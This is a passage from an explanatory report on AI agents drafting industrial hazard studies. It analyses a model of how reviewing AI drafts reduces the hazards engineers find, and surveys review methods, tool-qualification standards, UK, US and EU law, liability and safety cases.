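| Framing | 23.8 | 88.8 |
| Framing and attention | 7.1 | 72.1 |
| Framing, attention and confidence | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| All four | 3.0 | 68.0 |

The engineer and the AI together find 68% of the issues, compared with 85% for the engineer alone. Most of this drop is due to changes in the engineer's attention.

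For any number of reviewers, k, the formula is:

share found = a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − s × t × h)ᵏ]

Here a is the AI's share (0.65), h is the engineer's (0.85), t is the time factor (0.6), and s is the product of the other three factors (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168).

### Three other ways to divide the work

Siddique's name for this arrangement is Serial Dependency, and the paper compares it with three others.

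In Independent Analysis, the engineers and the AI each analyse the system without seeing one another's work, and a lead analyst then merges the lists:

share found = 1 − ρ × u − (1 − ρ) × (1 − h)ᵏ × (1 − a)

The correlation between the analysts (ρ) is 0.3, and the probability that they all share a blind spot (u) is 0.4. With three engineers and the AI, the result is 88%.

In Tool Augmentation, the engineers do all the safety reasoning, and the AI only formats worksheets, fills in templates and looks up clauses in standards:

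share found = h × (1 − ε × δ)

A task that seems clerical may involve safety reasoning. For example, an AI tidying a worksheet could merge two rows that describe different hazards. Siddique assumes that this happens with probability ε = 0.03 and affects half of the issues (δ = 0.5). The result is 84%, and the clerical work takes 30% less time.

In Human-Initiated Exploration, the engineer finishes an analysis first and then asks the AI what is missing:

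share found = h + (1 − h) × c × (1 − r) × a

The engineer accepts a share c (0.7) of the AI's valid suggestions, and the engineer's list narrows the AI's own search by a fraction r (0.3). This gives 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90, the best result of the four.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Siddique acknowledges that none of the values comes from measurements of safety work, but expects the conclusions to hold across a wide range of them. The conclusion about reviewing drafts holds across a narrower range. If the AI finds 65% of the issues, a reviewer who keeps at least 67% of their normal ability does as well as an engineer working alone. The assumed factors leave the reviewer with only 10%. Milder factors of 0.95, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 would leave 68%, and 85.3% of the issues would be found, slightly more than without AI. A shadow probably exists, but its size determines whether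 it outweighs the benefit of the draft.

The paper also misstates how good the AI has to be. According to the formula, one reviewer with an AI draft matches the engineer working alone when:

a = h × (1 − s × t) ÷ (1 − s × t × h) = 0.85 × 0.899 ÷ 0.914 = 0.84

Siddique gives 0.74, which would be right if the reviewer kept half of their ability rather than a tenth. If a company used 0.74 as its pass mark, its reviewers would end up with 76% of the issues under the same model, about nine points below what one of them would find alone. An AI that finds more than 84% would improve the result even under these pessimistic assumptions. No published test shows whether the best agents of December 2026 exceed 84% for real plants.

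Together, the mechanisms do less harm than the sum of their effects would suggest, although Siddique says they do far more. The four losses are 20%, 70%, 30% and 40%, which add up to 160% and would leave the reviewer with no ability. Multiplying the shares that remain after each loss leaves the reviewer with 10% of their ability.

The model also assumes that an engineer with 60% of the time finds 60% as much. People tend to find obvious hazards first, so the engineer may find more than that. But the AI's draft probably contains the obvious hazards already, and the ones it lacks may be hard for the engineer too. In that case, even a reviewer not influenced by the draft would find fewer than 95% of the issues. The formulas also count every issue equally and assume that a reviewer never strikes out a correct row.

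The 88% figure for Independent Analysis needs the most care because Siddique compares three engineers and an AI with one engineer. The table below adds two fairer comparisons, calculated with the same formulas and values.

| Arrangement | Engineers | Issues found |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer works alone | 1 | 85% |
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 1 | 68% |
| AI drafts, engineers review | 3 | 73% |
| Engineers work separately, no AI | 3 | 87.8% |
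| Engineers and AI work separately | 3 | 87.9% |
| AI does clerical work only | 1 | 84% |
| Engineer works first, AI then looks for gaps | 1 | 90% |

Three engineers working separately find 87.8% without any AI, so the AI adds only about 0.15 percentage points. Separate work still looks much better than joint review of a draft (88% against 73%), but nearly all of the benefit comes from having three independent engineers.

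The formula for separate work is also inconsistent with the rest of the model. For one engineer and no AI, it gives 77.5% rather than 85%, because it subtracts 12 points for shared blind spots even when the engineer works alone. Adding the AI raises the figure to 84.3%, so an independent AI could help considerably at a company with only one analyst available. The same subtraction also limits any team to 88%, even one with a perfect AI.

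The 90% figure for letting the engineer work first is a like-for-like comparison, but it assumes that the engineer keeps the full time. Siddique describes schedule pressure as a risk here too, but the formula omits it. If the engineer loses more than about 8% of that time, this approach is no better than working without AI.

### Evidence from people working with AI

Siddique cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which 758 consultants did business tasks with or without GPT-4. The AI improved performance on some tasks, but on a task beyond its abilities, the consultants who used it did 19 percentage points worse than those who did not. Siddique regards this as direct evidence that the way people and AI work together determines whether the AI helps. However, the experiment did not compare consultants who started from an AI draft with consultants who worked first and consulted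 the AI afterwards. It better supports the simpler conclusion that skilled people do not reliably notice when a task is beyond the AI. That is a concern for hazard studies, although a business case is a very different task and GPT-4 is now an old model.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, studied hazard analysis itself. They used one version of ChatGPT for an STPA of an automatic emergency brake and of a system that manages electricity demand, and tried three ways of working:

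- The experts made one request for the whole analysis.
- They made a separate request for each step but did not question the answers.
- They made a separate request for each step, and analysed each answer before they wrote the next request.

The study compared the unsafe control actions from each method with those that human experts had published earlier for the same two systems. The single request produced some new ones but missed some of the published ones. Both step-by-step methods found all the published ones and more. The method in which experts analysed every answer found the most, but it also required the most time and skill.

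In this study, experts who worked from AI output did better than the earlier experts who worked without it. This is some evidence, though not strong, that reading AI output first limits experts' thinking less than Siddique suggests. No group of experts spent the same extra time on the two systems without ChatGPT, so the improvement may come from a second look by new people. The published analyses were also easy to improve on in places. For one braking command, the published analysis listed only four unsafe control actions. And a count of additional findings does not show how many hazards the experts would have thought of if they had not read ChatGPT's answers first.

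A reviewer's impression of a draft can be misleading. Qi and colleagues also compared a prompt written for STPA with a general prompt template on 38 control actions. The STPA prompt raised the share of correct entries by six percentage points but produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per control action. A reviewer who judges a draft by the number of mistakes in it would prefer the STPA prompt, even though its drafts leave out more.

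*Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's risk assessments of motorised gates, transport vehicles, weaving machines and printing presses agreed completely with the reference answers after expert feedback. But the experts already had those answers, from a published report that specifies the required performance level for each case. They compared ChatGPT's answers with the report, noted every difference and prompted again.

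The people correcting ChatGPT in this experiment already had the answers, so agreement at the end was almost guaranteed. An engineer reviewing a new machine has no list of answers and has to notice mistakes and omissions without one. The experts' rating of 4.95 out of 5 for time efficiency is an opinion, not a measured saving. ChatGPT also suggested scenarios that were not in the reference, which is a more useful finding.

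Some companies may not review AI drafts at all. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports on a survey by Tradesafe, a vendor of safety products. Only 23% of the safety professionals surveyed said that AI-generated safety documents, such as lockout procedures for isolating a machine before repairs, get an independent review before use. Of the workers surveyed, 36% had found faults in such documents, including missing steps. A worker following a procedure at the machine may notice a missing step, but a hazard study seldom gets such a practical test before the plant is running.

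Britain's safety regulator, HSE, has begun to study the problem directly. Its contract notice *ThinkSHARP* (2025) describes a project on "cognitive resilience" for which the consultancy Emlyn Square was to run surveys and interviews, and to help apply STPA with the University of Nottingham. HSE (2026) then invited engineers and safety professionals in critical infrastructure and the process industries to complete an anonymous ten-minute survey by 17 April 2026. HSE's listed work for 2026/27 includes the project's subject, the effect on human performance of "cognitive offloading", which means leaving part of one's thinking to a tool.

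The survey's results do not appear to be public yet. They may show how often engineers start from an AI draft and whether their schedules have become shorter, but they cannot show how many hazards engineers miss, because engineers cannot report hazards they did not notice.

### The case for AI drafts

Much of the effort in a hazard study goes into typing, formatting, cross-referencing and copying tag numbers. If an AI takes over this work, the engineers can spend more time thinking about the plant. Siddique's model supports this use, with a loss of only about one percentage point. The formula does not include the possibility that engineers spend the saved time looking for hazards, which may turn the loss into a gain.

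Comparing AI drafts with the work of a good engineer who has enough time also sets a standard that many projects do not meet. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper that does not test its claim, argues that language models could make hazard analysis manageable for teams that build software with machine-learning components and would otherwise improvise. If the alternative is no structured analysis, a draft that leads reviewers to 68% of the issues is a large improvement.

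AI can also widen the search for risks. Qi and colleagues divide risks according to who knows about them. A language model can point out well-documented risks that a team might forget, but only the people who work at a plant can identify the risks specific to it, such as a valve that operators habitually leave half open. An engineer and an AI should therefore find more risks together than either would alone, provided that the AI's list does not stop the engineer from contributing local knowledge.

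Engineers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* argues that a language model can help bypass it. An engineer who designed the tank's overfill cut-off may not try very hard to imagine how it could fail. An AI told to find flaws in the finished analysis has no reputation to protect. Siddique describes a recent tool by Shentu and Trapp that works roughly this way. Engineers build a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of causes, and the AI suggests causes they left out.

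The benefit depends on whether engineers take the suggestions seriously. Thomas and Wagner, in *Culture Clashes*, warn of unwarranted rejection as well as over-reliance. An engineer who has just deleted ten useless suggestions may delete the eleventh without much thought, even if it describes a fatal accident that the team overlooked. In Siddique's model, increasing the share of valid suggestions that the engineer accepts from 0.7 to 1 raises the result from 89.8% to 91.8%, which removes about a fifth of the remaining omissions.

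### Reviews that look for what is missing

The easiest improvement is to change the order of work. Before opening the agent's draft, the engineer spends a fixed time on each node and lists hazards in a few words each, without ratings. The engineer then compares the two lists. Hazards that only the engineer found stay in the study, and anyone who deletes a hazard that only the agent found has to record a reason. Siddique cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which "cognitive forcing", steps that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, significantly reduced over-reliance.

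If the company has two reviewers available, it can have one check each row against the drawings and the other look for missing hazards without seeing the draft. This prevents checking from using up all the time for searching, which is the largest loss in Siddique's model. The second reviewer should have different experience from the people who set up the agent, and preferably access to evidence that the agent lacked. For example, the reviewer may learn from an hour with a night-shift operator that two tanks have almost identical labels, which no drawing shows.

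A simple program can make some omissions visible by listing every vessel, valve, operator action and operating mode that appears in no row of the draft. For the fuel depot, it might print "operator selects receiving tank: no rows". The reviewer then has a specific entry to deal with and doesn't have to spot the omission unaided. The program only works for items that appear in the drawings, procedures or equipment register, so somebody still has to look for anything those documents leave out.

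The questions that accompany a draft matter too. Tetteh and colleagues include "Review Prompting", "Challenge Encouragement" and "Scope Confirmation" among the principles for their STPA tool. A general question such as "Is anything missing?" is easy to answer with "no". Specific ones make the reviewer think about the plant:

- What happens in this node during start-up?
- Which hazards here would an operator mention that a designer would not?
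- Which past incident at a similar site has no matching row?

An engineer should write these questions for the type of plant, because an agent that has overlooked a subject may not ask about it either.

The company should set the hours for review before anyone sees how quickly the agent works. In Siddique's example, managers cut a 40-hour analysis to 24 hours because the AI finished its part in minutes. If a draft saves 16 hours of typing, reviewers can spend at least some of them searching for omissions. The company should also record the time spent checking the draft separately from the time spent searching, since a total of 40 hours doesn't show whether anyone searched.

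Only some documents need this effort. Thomas and Wagner sort uses of language models by how much the model decides, how serious the impact is, and how easily people can observe a fault in the result. While bad formatting in a worksheet is harmless and obvious, a missing cause in a LOPA is serious and hard to notice, so a LOPA justifies a second analyst even in a small project.

A company can test how well its reviewers notice missing hazards. Before a review, a colleague removes a few confirmed hazards from a copy of the draft, keeps a record and restores them afterwards. If reviewers find only two of ten removed hazards, their approval of other studies is weak evidence that those studies are complete. Reviewers should know that the company runs these tests, but not when, and the results should not count against individuals. Otherwise, reviewers may concentrate on finding the removed hazards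 and neglect the rest of the review.

The study should record who proposed each hazard and whether that person had already seen the agent's draft. Siddique points out that two failure tables can look identical even though engineers thought through one and merely accepted the other. An outside assessor who receives only the finished table cannot tell whether engineers thought it through.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) at the University of York advises companies to build a wider system around a generative AI tool to compensate for the tool's failures. It warns that the effort may be closer to developing custom software than to using a purchased program. Estimates of the time an agent saves should include this effort.

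### An experiment to measure the effect

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each arrangement. A fairly small study could settle the central question of how well reviewers can still find hazards after reading a draft.

The researchers would choose several plant sections for which independent expert teams and incident records have established, say, 20 hazards each. They would write a sound draft for each section and remove seven hazards at random from each draft. Some engineers would analyse the section from scratch, and others would review the incomplete draft. Both groups would have the same documents and the same amount of time. The researchers would then compare how many of the seven removed hazards each group found.

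Suppose engineers working from scratch find 85% of the removed hazards. Under Siddique's assumptions, reviewers given the same time would find 14% of them (0.168 × 0.85). If the AI finds 65% of all hazards, reviewers would need to find 57% of the removed ones to match an engineer working alone. A small trial could distinguish 14% from 57%. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average for 12 engineers has a standard error of about six points.

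To test the alternatives, one more group would list hazards before seeing the draft, and another would complete an analysis before receiving the AI's suggestions. Each engineer could work under every arrangement in random order, with a different section for each, so that a few unusually good engineers do not skew the results.

The same trial could measure the separate mechanisms. Screen recordings would show how the engineers divide their time between checking and searching. Their private notes would reveal hazards they thought of but dropped because the draft didn't include them. Repeating some sessions in 60% of the original time would show whether the number of findings falls in proportion to the time.

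A real agent probably misses harder hazards than those removed at random, so the researchers should repeat the trial with an agent's actual drafts and report its model and version. They should also plant wrong rows and false safeguards, such as the tank alarm that shares its sensor with the gauge. Reviewers may be much better than lone engineers at removing these errors, and a company would want to weigh that benefit against the omissions.

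A single session cannot show how reviewers change over years. Siddique conjectures that they are strongly influenced at first, then learn to compensate, and may later become complacent. Their own skill may also change. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) includes workforce deskilling among its topics. Siddique's model assumes that an engineer working alone always finds 85% of the hazards, but one who has only ever corrected drafts may never have learned to find that many. Researchers could test this by asking the same engineers each year to analyse a new section without AI.

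## What safety standards and regulators ask for

If reviewers cannot be relied on to notice what an agent left out, a company needs other grounds for trusting the agent's hazard list. Engineers already face a similar problem with the software they use to build safety systems. A faulty compiler, for example, can put an error into a shutdown controller even if the programmer's code is right. Safety standards deal with this through tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is fit for a particular use. The more harm an error in the tool could do, the more evidence the company needs.

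### How the standards classify tools

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has three classes for the software tools that engineers use during development.

| Class | What an error in the tool could do | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the safety system's code or data | Text editor | None specific to the tool |
| T2 | Leave a defect undetected, but not create one | Program that measures test coverage | Clear documentation, and an assessment of how the tool could fail and how far engineers rely on it |
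| T3 | Put an error into the code or data | Compiler | The same, plus evidence that the tool works as documented |

For a T3 tool, the evidence can come from successful use on similar projects, tests of the tool, or both. Each new version needs its own qualification, although evidence for the previous version may count if the changes are unlikely to matter.

The automotive standard ISO 26262 combines two judgements about a tool into a tool confidence level (TCL), according to Validas, a company that works on tool qualification. Tool impact (TI) is whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into the product or leave one undetected. Tool error detection (TD) is how likely somebody is to catch the error elsewhere in the process.

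| Could an error affect safety? | Chance of catching it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No (TI1) | Any | TCL1 |
| Yes (TI2) | High (TD1) | TCL1 |
| Yes (TI2) | Medium (TD2) | TCL2 |
| Yes (TI2) | Low or unknown (TD3) | TCL3 |

A higher level means the tool needs more evidence, not that it deserves more confidence. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification, but Validas warns that engineers must then verify everything the tool produces. For TCL2 and TCL3, ISO 26262 lists four qualification methods: a record of past use, an evaluation of how the developer built the tool, validation tests, and development under a safety standard.

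### Classifying a hazard-analysis agent

No standards body appears to have published a classification of hazard-analysis agents. The entries below apply the definitions to four tasks, because the same agent can fall into different classes depending on what a company uses it for.

| Task | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Format a finished worksheet | T1 | TI2, TD1: TCL1, if software compares the rows before and after |
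| List the hazards of a new design | T1, read literally | TI2, TD3: TCL3 |
| Search the engineers' finished study for gaps | T2, by analogy | TI2, TD3: TCL3, if the company drops another check because of it |
| Calculate a limit that engineers load into a safety controller | T3 | TI2, TD1: TCL1, if separate software repeats the calculation |

IEC 61508 classifies tools by what can reach the safety system's code and data. A hazard list contains neither, and the standard's examples of T1 tools include requirements and design support tools that generate no code, so an agent that lists hazards could fall in T1. Oddly, an agent that leads a company to buy a SIL 1 cut-off for the fuel tank instead of a SIL 2 one could then need less evidence than the compiler for that cut-off's software. A company could argue for T3 because a hazard study contributes indirectly to everything that follows from it,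 but the same argument would also put the engineers' word processor in T3.

ISO 26262 fits better because it covers the effect on the whole product. If an agent omits a hazardous event, the car gets no safety goal for it, so the tool impact is TI2. The tool confidence level then depends on the detection rating, which is harder to settle. A company could claim TD1 because engineers review every draft. That would give TCL1, and nobody would have to test the agent.

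That claim needs evidence of how well reviewers catch the agent's errors. If a colleague secretly removes hazards from a draft and the reviewers miss most of the omissions, the agent belongs in TCL3. The same reviewers may catch nearly every invented component, so the company should rate each type of error separately and use the worst result.

### Where the tool rules fit badly

Tests can't be relied on to reveal a hazard missing from the hazard list, because engineers derive the requirements and tests from that list. If the list does not include petrol going to the wrong tank, nobody writes a requirement to prevent it, and the finished system can pass every test. A compiler error is easier to find because it makes the program behave differently from its requirements, which gives tests many chances to reveal it.

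Variable output causes a different problem, because engineers normally expect a tool that has passed a test to pass it again under the same conditions. An agent that lists a hazard in only half of its runs has a 50% chance of passing a single-run test. Requiring it to pass five independent runs reduces that chance to about 3%. Mixed results across the runs would also show that the agent is unsuitable for single-run use, which a conventional tool test would not examine.

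Suppliers also change models faster than companies can test them. If a full test takes three months and the supplier replaces the model every two, the company will never finish testing a model before it is replaced. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment to the European railway software standard EN 50716 recommends recording the versions of changing models, data and external services. It also recommends considering local copies in case a supplier withdraws the tool. A company that uses a model over the internet usually cannot keep a copy, so it may need a contract that keeps the tested version available.

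The railway draft also contains a note that AI tools can belong to T1, T2 or T3, which supports classifying the task rather than the technology. The draft adds guidance but no new technical requirements. The European committee sent it out for comment in April 2026, and iTeh Standards lists its publication for April 2027.

Validation is the most practical of ISO 26262's four tool qualification methods to apply to an agent. A record of past use is weak evidence, because a missed hazard may go unnoticed for years. Few companies can inspect how a model's developer trained it, and developers of general-purpose models do not normally follow a functional safety standard. Validation, however, requires a specification to test against. This could be a stated level of recall on known fatal hazards at petrol depots, since "find all the hazards" is too open-ended to test.

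### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is the main international document on AI in safety systems. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to design and develop safety functions. The last category can include hazard-analysis agents.

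ISO/IEC list three steps for reducing risk: make the design inherently safe, add protective devices, and inform users. TR 5469 deals only with AI for protective devices and offers no method for the other two steps, but a hazard study affects all three. For the fuel tank, the study could lead a company to store less petrol, install a cut-off or rewrite the filling procedure, and only the cut-off is clearly within the document's scope. Hazard identification also comes before anyone has decided that the plant needs a protective device.

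TR 5469 classifies AI technology by how well existing safety methods apply to it. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology fully with those methods, Class II only partly, and Class III not at all. A large language model falls in Class II at best, since nobody can trace its individual answers to a specification. TR 5469 also defines usage levels, which range from A for AI inside a safety function to D for AI that cannot affect one. Level B covers AI used to develop a safety function.

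*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and helps operators understand the situation. This AI has usage level D because a separate, conventional shutdown system performs the safety function. The same reasoning would not apply to an agent that helps specify the shutdown system, because the agent's mistake could make that system too weak, however well the company separates the two computers.

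The document is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. In it, ISO/IEC acknowledge that mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI and that some explicitly forbid its use. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as an Indian Standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), without adding any requirements.

### The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 series

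ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is in preparation. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of the international committees for AI and for functional safety. The scope of Part 1, as given in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, includes AI used to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. "Verify" is new compared with TR 5469 and could extend the scope to agents that check other people's work. Companies are to use the series alongside existing safety standards.

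The TS 22440 series was still a draft in autumn 2026, so its text may change and a company cannot yet claim to comply with a published version. The comment period for Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety systems, listed the series as a draft in June, and the hydrogen paper cited a committee draft in October.

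ELISA highlight Annex C, on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which is the part of the draft most relevant to hazard-analysis agents. The draft is not freely available, so outsiders depend on descriptions of it. Siddique writes that the annex treats an AI tool's output as correct or incorrect and then addresses whether people can catch the errors. ISO 26262 combines impact and detection in a similar way. Siddique is a critic of the approach and lists Part 1 under a different title from DIN's, so anyone planning to use the annex should check the draft itself.

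### Should a company qualify the tool or the workflow?

Siddique argues that qualifying the tool is not enough. A plausible but incomplete hazard list is not a malfunction under current definitions, and certifying the agent alone would not show whether its list had narrowed the reviewers' thinking.

Siddique therefore wants companies to qualify the workflow, which includes the agent, the people, the order of their work and the time they have. An independent assessor would ask how people and AI divided each part of the analysis. If engineers reviewed an AI draft, the assessor would want evidence that the AI performs well enough on comparable work that starting from its draft doesn't lower the quality of the analysis. The assessor would also ask where the entries came from. If the AI produced most of them and engineers only edited the wording, the study can be no more complete than the AI's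 list, however experienced the engineers are.

Safety standards already regulate more than tools. IEC 61508 requires competent people for every safety activity and an independent assessment of functional safety. Depending mainly on the consequences of a failure, the assessor must be an independent person, department or organisation. ISO 26262 requires someone outside the responsible department to review the hazard analysis and risk assessment. One could therefore argue that a company that lets an agent make the safety judgements while unqualified staff approve them is already breaking the rules, and that a new kind of qualification would only add paperwork.

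Another practical objection is that no qualification would last long enough to be useful if every change of staff counted as a new workflow. A company can test one version of an agent and use it on ten projects, each with different engineers and deadlines.

The reply is right about the duties but does not fully address how assessors check them. An independent assessor usually sees the same finished analysis as everyone else, with the same rows missing. A competent engineer may also have had only an hour to review a draft that needed a day. The existing rules give an assessor grounds to ask about this, but they do not require asking whether the engineers listed hazards before they opened the draft.

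A limited form of workflow qualification would avoid most of the cost. The company would test the agent once per version and set the order of work, the minimum review time and the required experience as conditions for its use. Assessors would then check those conditions on each project, as they already check competence. The company would repeat the workflow test only if it changed a condition.

### Britain's goal-setting law

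British law sets goals and mostly lets companies choose how to meet them. HSE says that the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 therefore applies whatever technology a company uses, and that those who create a risk are best placed to control it. If a company uses AI in a way that affects health and safety at work, it must assess the risks, including cyber security threats, and reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable".

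HSE's page does not specifically mention hazard-analysis agents, but a study that determines a plant's protective equipment affects safety, so a cautious company would assess the agent too. "Reasonably practicable" means that a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Having an engineer list hazards before opening the agent's draft takes only an hour, so a company would struggle to justify leaving it out for a major-hazard site.

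At large chemical and fuel sites, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 also require the operator to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. The operator has to demonstrate to the regulators that it has done so, and they can ask how it produced its hazard studies.

HSE has also surveyed how industry uses AI. Chambers and colleagues collected 247 uses in 14 sectors from HSE staff and an anonymous survey that ran from August to November 2024. The largest specific category, at 25.1% of uses, was generating health and safety documents such as risk assessments. Some respondents used AI to help produce or carry out HAZOPs, or to help with calculations for areas where explosive gas may be present.

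These figures show that companies were already using AI for this work in 2024, but not how common this was. HSE distributed the survey mainly through LinkedIn, where people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. A program sorted the answers into categories and was right about 87% of the time on a sample of 100. Whittaker, writing about HSE's May 2025 report on the research, notes that the answers were self-reported.

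The evidence behind a respondent's claim can be thin. One respondent reported that GPT-4 wrote safety documents with more than 90% accuracy, but the database entry for assurance is "N/A". The company did have managers check the documents, and it did not use the model for high-risk operations. Other respondents used mandatory human approval, testing, audits and third-party reviews, though the third party was sometimes another part of the same company. Chambers and colleagues list TR 5469 among the standards that respondents said they followed. TR 5469 contains no requirements, so following it is weaker evidence than complying with a standard.

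The UK government is funding research on the gaps. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists 20 projects, chosen from more than 300 applications, with seed grants of up to £200,000 each. One is Safe Artificial Intelligence for High Hazard Environments (SAFEHAZ), led by HSE's science centre and the consultancy Emlyn Square. HSE describes institute-supported research on how AI affects process safety at major-hazard sites, and its plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how the law applies to AI.

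### The American rule on who performs the analysis

US law is more specific about who must analyze hazards. The process safety standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers processes that contain large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals. It requires a team with expertise in engineering and process operations to perform the process hazard analysis. At least one member must be an employee with experience and knowledge of the particular process, and one must know the analysis method. The Environmental Protection Agency has a nearly identical rule to protect people and the environment outside the plant.

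An agent cannot take the employee's place, however much it knows about the process. The rule does not mention AI or forbid a team from starting with an AI draft. But the team has to perform the analysis, and an employer would struggle to show that the team did so if it merely signed an agent's worksheet. Notes of what the team discussed, added and rejected would be much better evidence than signatures.

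The rule also lists subjects the team must address, including previous incidents that could have been catastrophic, the failure of safeguards, the location of buildings and human factors. At least every five years, a team with the same qualifications must update the analysis. A company could have an agent check that a draft covers these subjects, but a section headed "human factors" may still omit a specific error, such as an operator selecting the wrong tank.

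### Whether EU law reaches an advisory tool

The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery, that require a third-party assessment, or if it is a safety component used in running critical infrastructure, such as gas or electricity supply. The Act's introduction describes these infrastructure components as systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself.

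An agent that only drafts a hazard study for engineers is not a component of the plant or machine and does not protect anyone directly. It is therefore probably not high-risk under these provisions, even if a mistake in its draft could eventually kill somebody. It could become high-risk if the company connected it to the plant and let it adjust shutdown limits.

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation about the models' capabilities and limitations, with an exception for some open-source models. A company that builds an agent can use this documentation to support an assessment of the agent, but it is unlikely to show how many hazards the agent misses at a fuel depot.

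The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a third-party assessment for safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions. An advisory agent performs no safety function in the machine, so this requirement does not apply to it. But the manufacturer must still ensure that somebody carries out a risk assessment of the machine, and must document it, whether an engineer or an agent writes the first draft.

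### What is binding and what is not

Standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are voluntary unless a law, licence or contract requires them. Even when they are voluntary, regulators and courts may use them to judge what a competent company would have done. The last column of the table gives the consequence for an agent that drafts a hazard study for engineers.

| Document | Legal status | Consequence for an advisory agent |
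|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety at Work etc. Act and major-hazard regulations | Binding in Britain | The company must control the risks, whatever tool it uses |
| OSHA process safety standard | Binding in the US for covered processes | A qualified team must perform the analysis |
| EU AI Act | Binding in the EU | High-risk rules probably do not apply |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | The manufacturer remains responsible for the risk assessment |
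| IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 | Voluntary, often required by contract | Tool rules, competent people and independent assessment |
| TR 5469 | Information | No requirements |
| TS 22440 and the railway amendment | Drafts | Nothing to comply with yet |

### Who is responsible for a wrong analysis

If an agent's mistake leaves the fuel tank with too weak a cut-off, the company that operates the tank is still responsible for its safety. For a machine, the manufacturer is responsible for the design and its risk assessment. An agent cannot hold a legal duty, and its failure to list a hazard is no more of a defence than a missing page in a handbook. Engineers who approve the study may also have professional duties.

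Suppliers can be held responsible for an accident even when the operator is too. After the Buncefield explosion, an English court convicted the companies that had supplied and installed the high-level switch, as well as companies that ran the site. It is uncertain whether a court would treat the supplier of a hazard-analysis agent in the same way, because engineers choose whether to accept the agent's output. The contract also matters, because a supplier that sells an agent as a drafting aid has promised less than one that advertises complete hazard studies.

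The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make claims against software suppliers easier. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured in an accident may be able to claim compensation from the supplier of a defective program without proving negligence. With an advisory agent, they would still have to show that the program was defective and that the defect caused the accident. Causation could be hard to show because engineers would have reviewed the agent's draft and other safeguards may also have failed.

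Tetteh and colleagues forbid their STPA tool to claim that an analysis meets regulatory requirements or is ready for certification, and require it to recommend review by a domain expert. These instructions make it harder for a user to mistake a draft for an approved study, but they do not transfer the supplier's duties to the user or give the user the time or knowledge to carry out the review.

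## How much evidence justifies relying on an agent

The company that operates a fuel tank remains responsible for it, so the company must decide how much evidence it needs before relying on an agent's work. Engineers usually set out such a decision in a safety case, a structured argument that something is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with one claim, divide it into smaller claims, give evidence for each, and answer the objections that could defeat the argument.

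A claim that an agent is dependable has to be specific because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, according to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) develops a safety case for a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. The main claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The case is unfinished. It indicates that a company could argue this once it had put the controls in place and collected the evidence, but it does not establish that the agent is safe to use now.

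### An agent that can only add scenarios

Suppose engineers at a petrol company finish their own study of how a tank could overfill. An agent then proposes scenarios they may have missed, but it cannot change or delete anything. The company could make this claim:

"When we use version 3 of the agent at our petrol depots after the engineers have signed off their study, every tank has at least as complete a study and at least as much protection as it would with the engineers' study alone."

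The claim does not include a figure for how often the agent misses scenarios. If the agent overlooks one, the study is as good as it was before, so the company mainly needs evidence about how the agent affects the engineers' work.

The agent may use only the finished study and the depot's current drawings, cable list, alarm list and operating procedures. If a drawing is illegible or out of date, the agent must report this and stop. The claim does not cover other liquids or other types of tank.

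| Supporting claim | Evidence | Objection that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot alter the engineers' rows | Software compares the study before and after every run | An engineer could overwrite a row by hand when accepting a proposal |
| The engineers' own study is as thorough as before | Hours and scenarios per tank, compared with earlier studies | Engineers may leave the difficult scenarios to the agent |
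| Engineers assess every proposal properly | A trial with planted true and false proposals, and a limit of 20 proposals per tank | After many useless proposals, they may reject a real one |
| An accepted scenario never reduces protection | Software adds its frequency to the total and credits no new safeguards | Engineers may copy a wrong description of a safeguard into another row |
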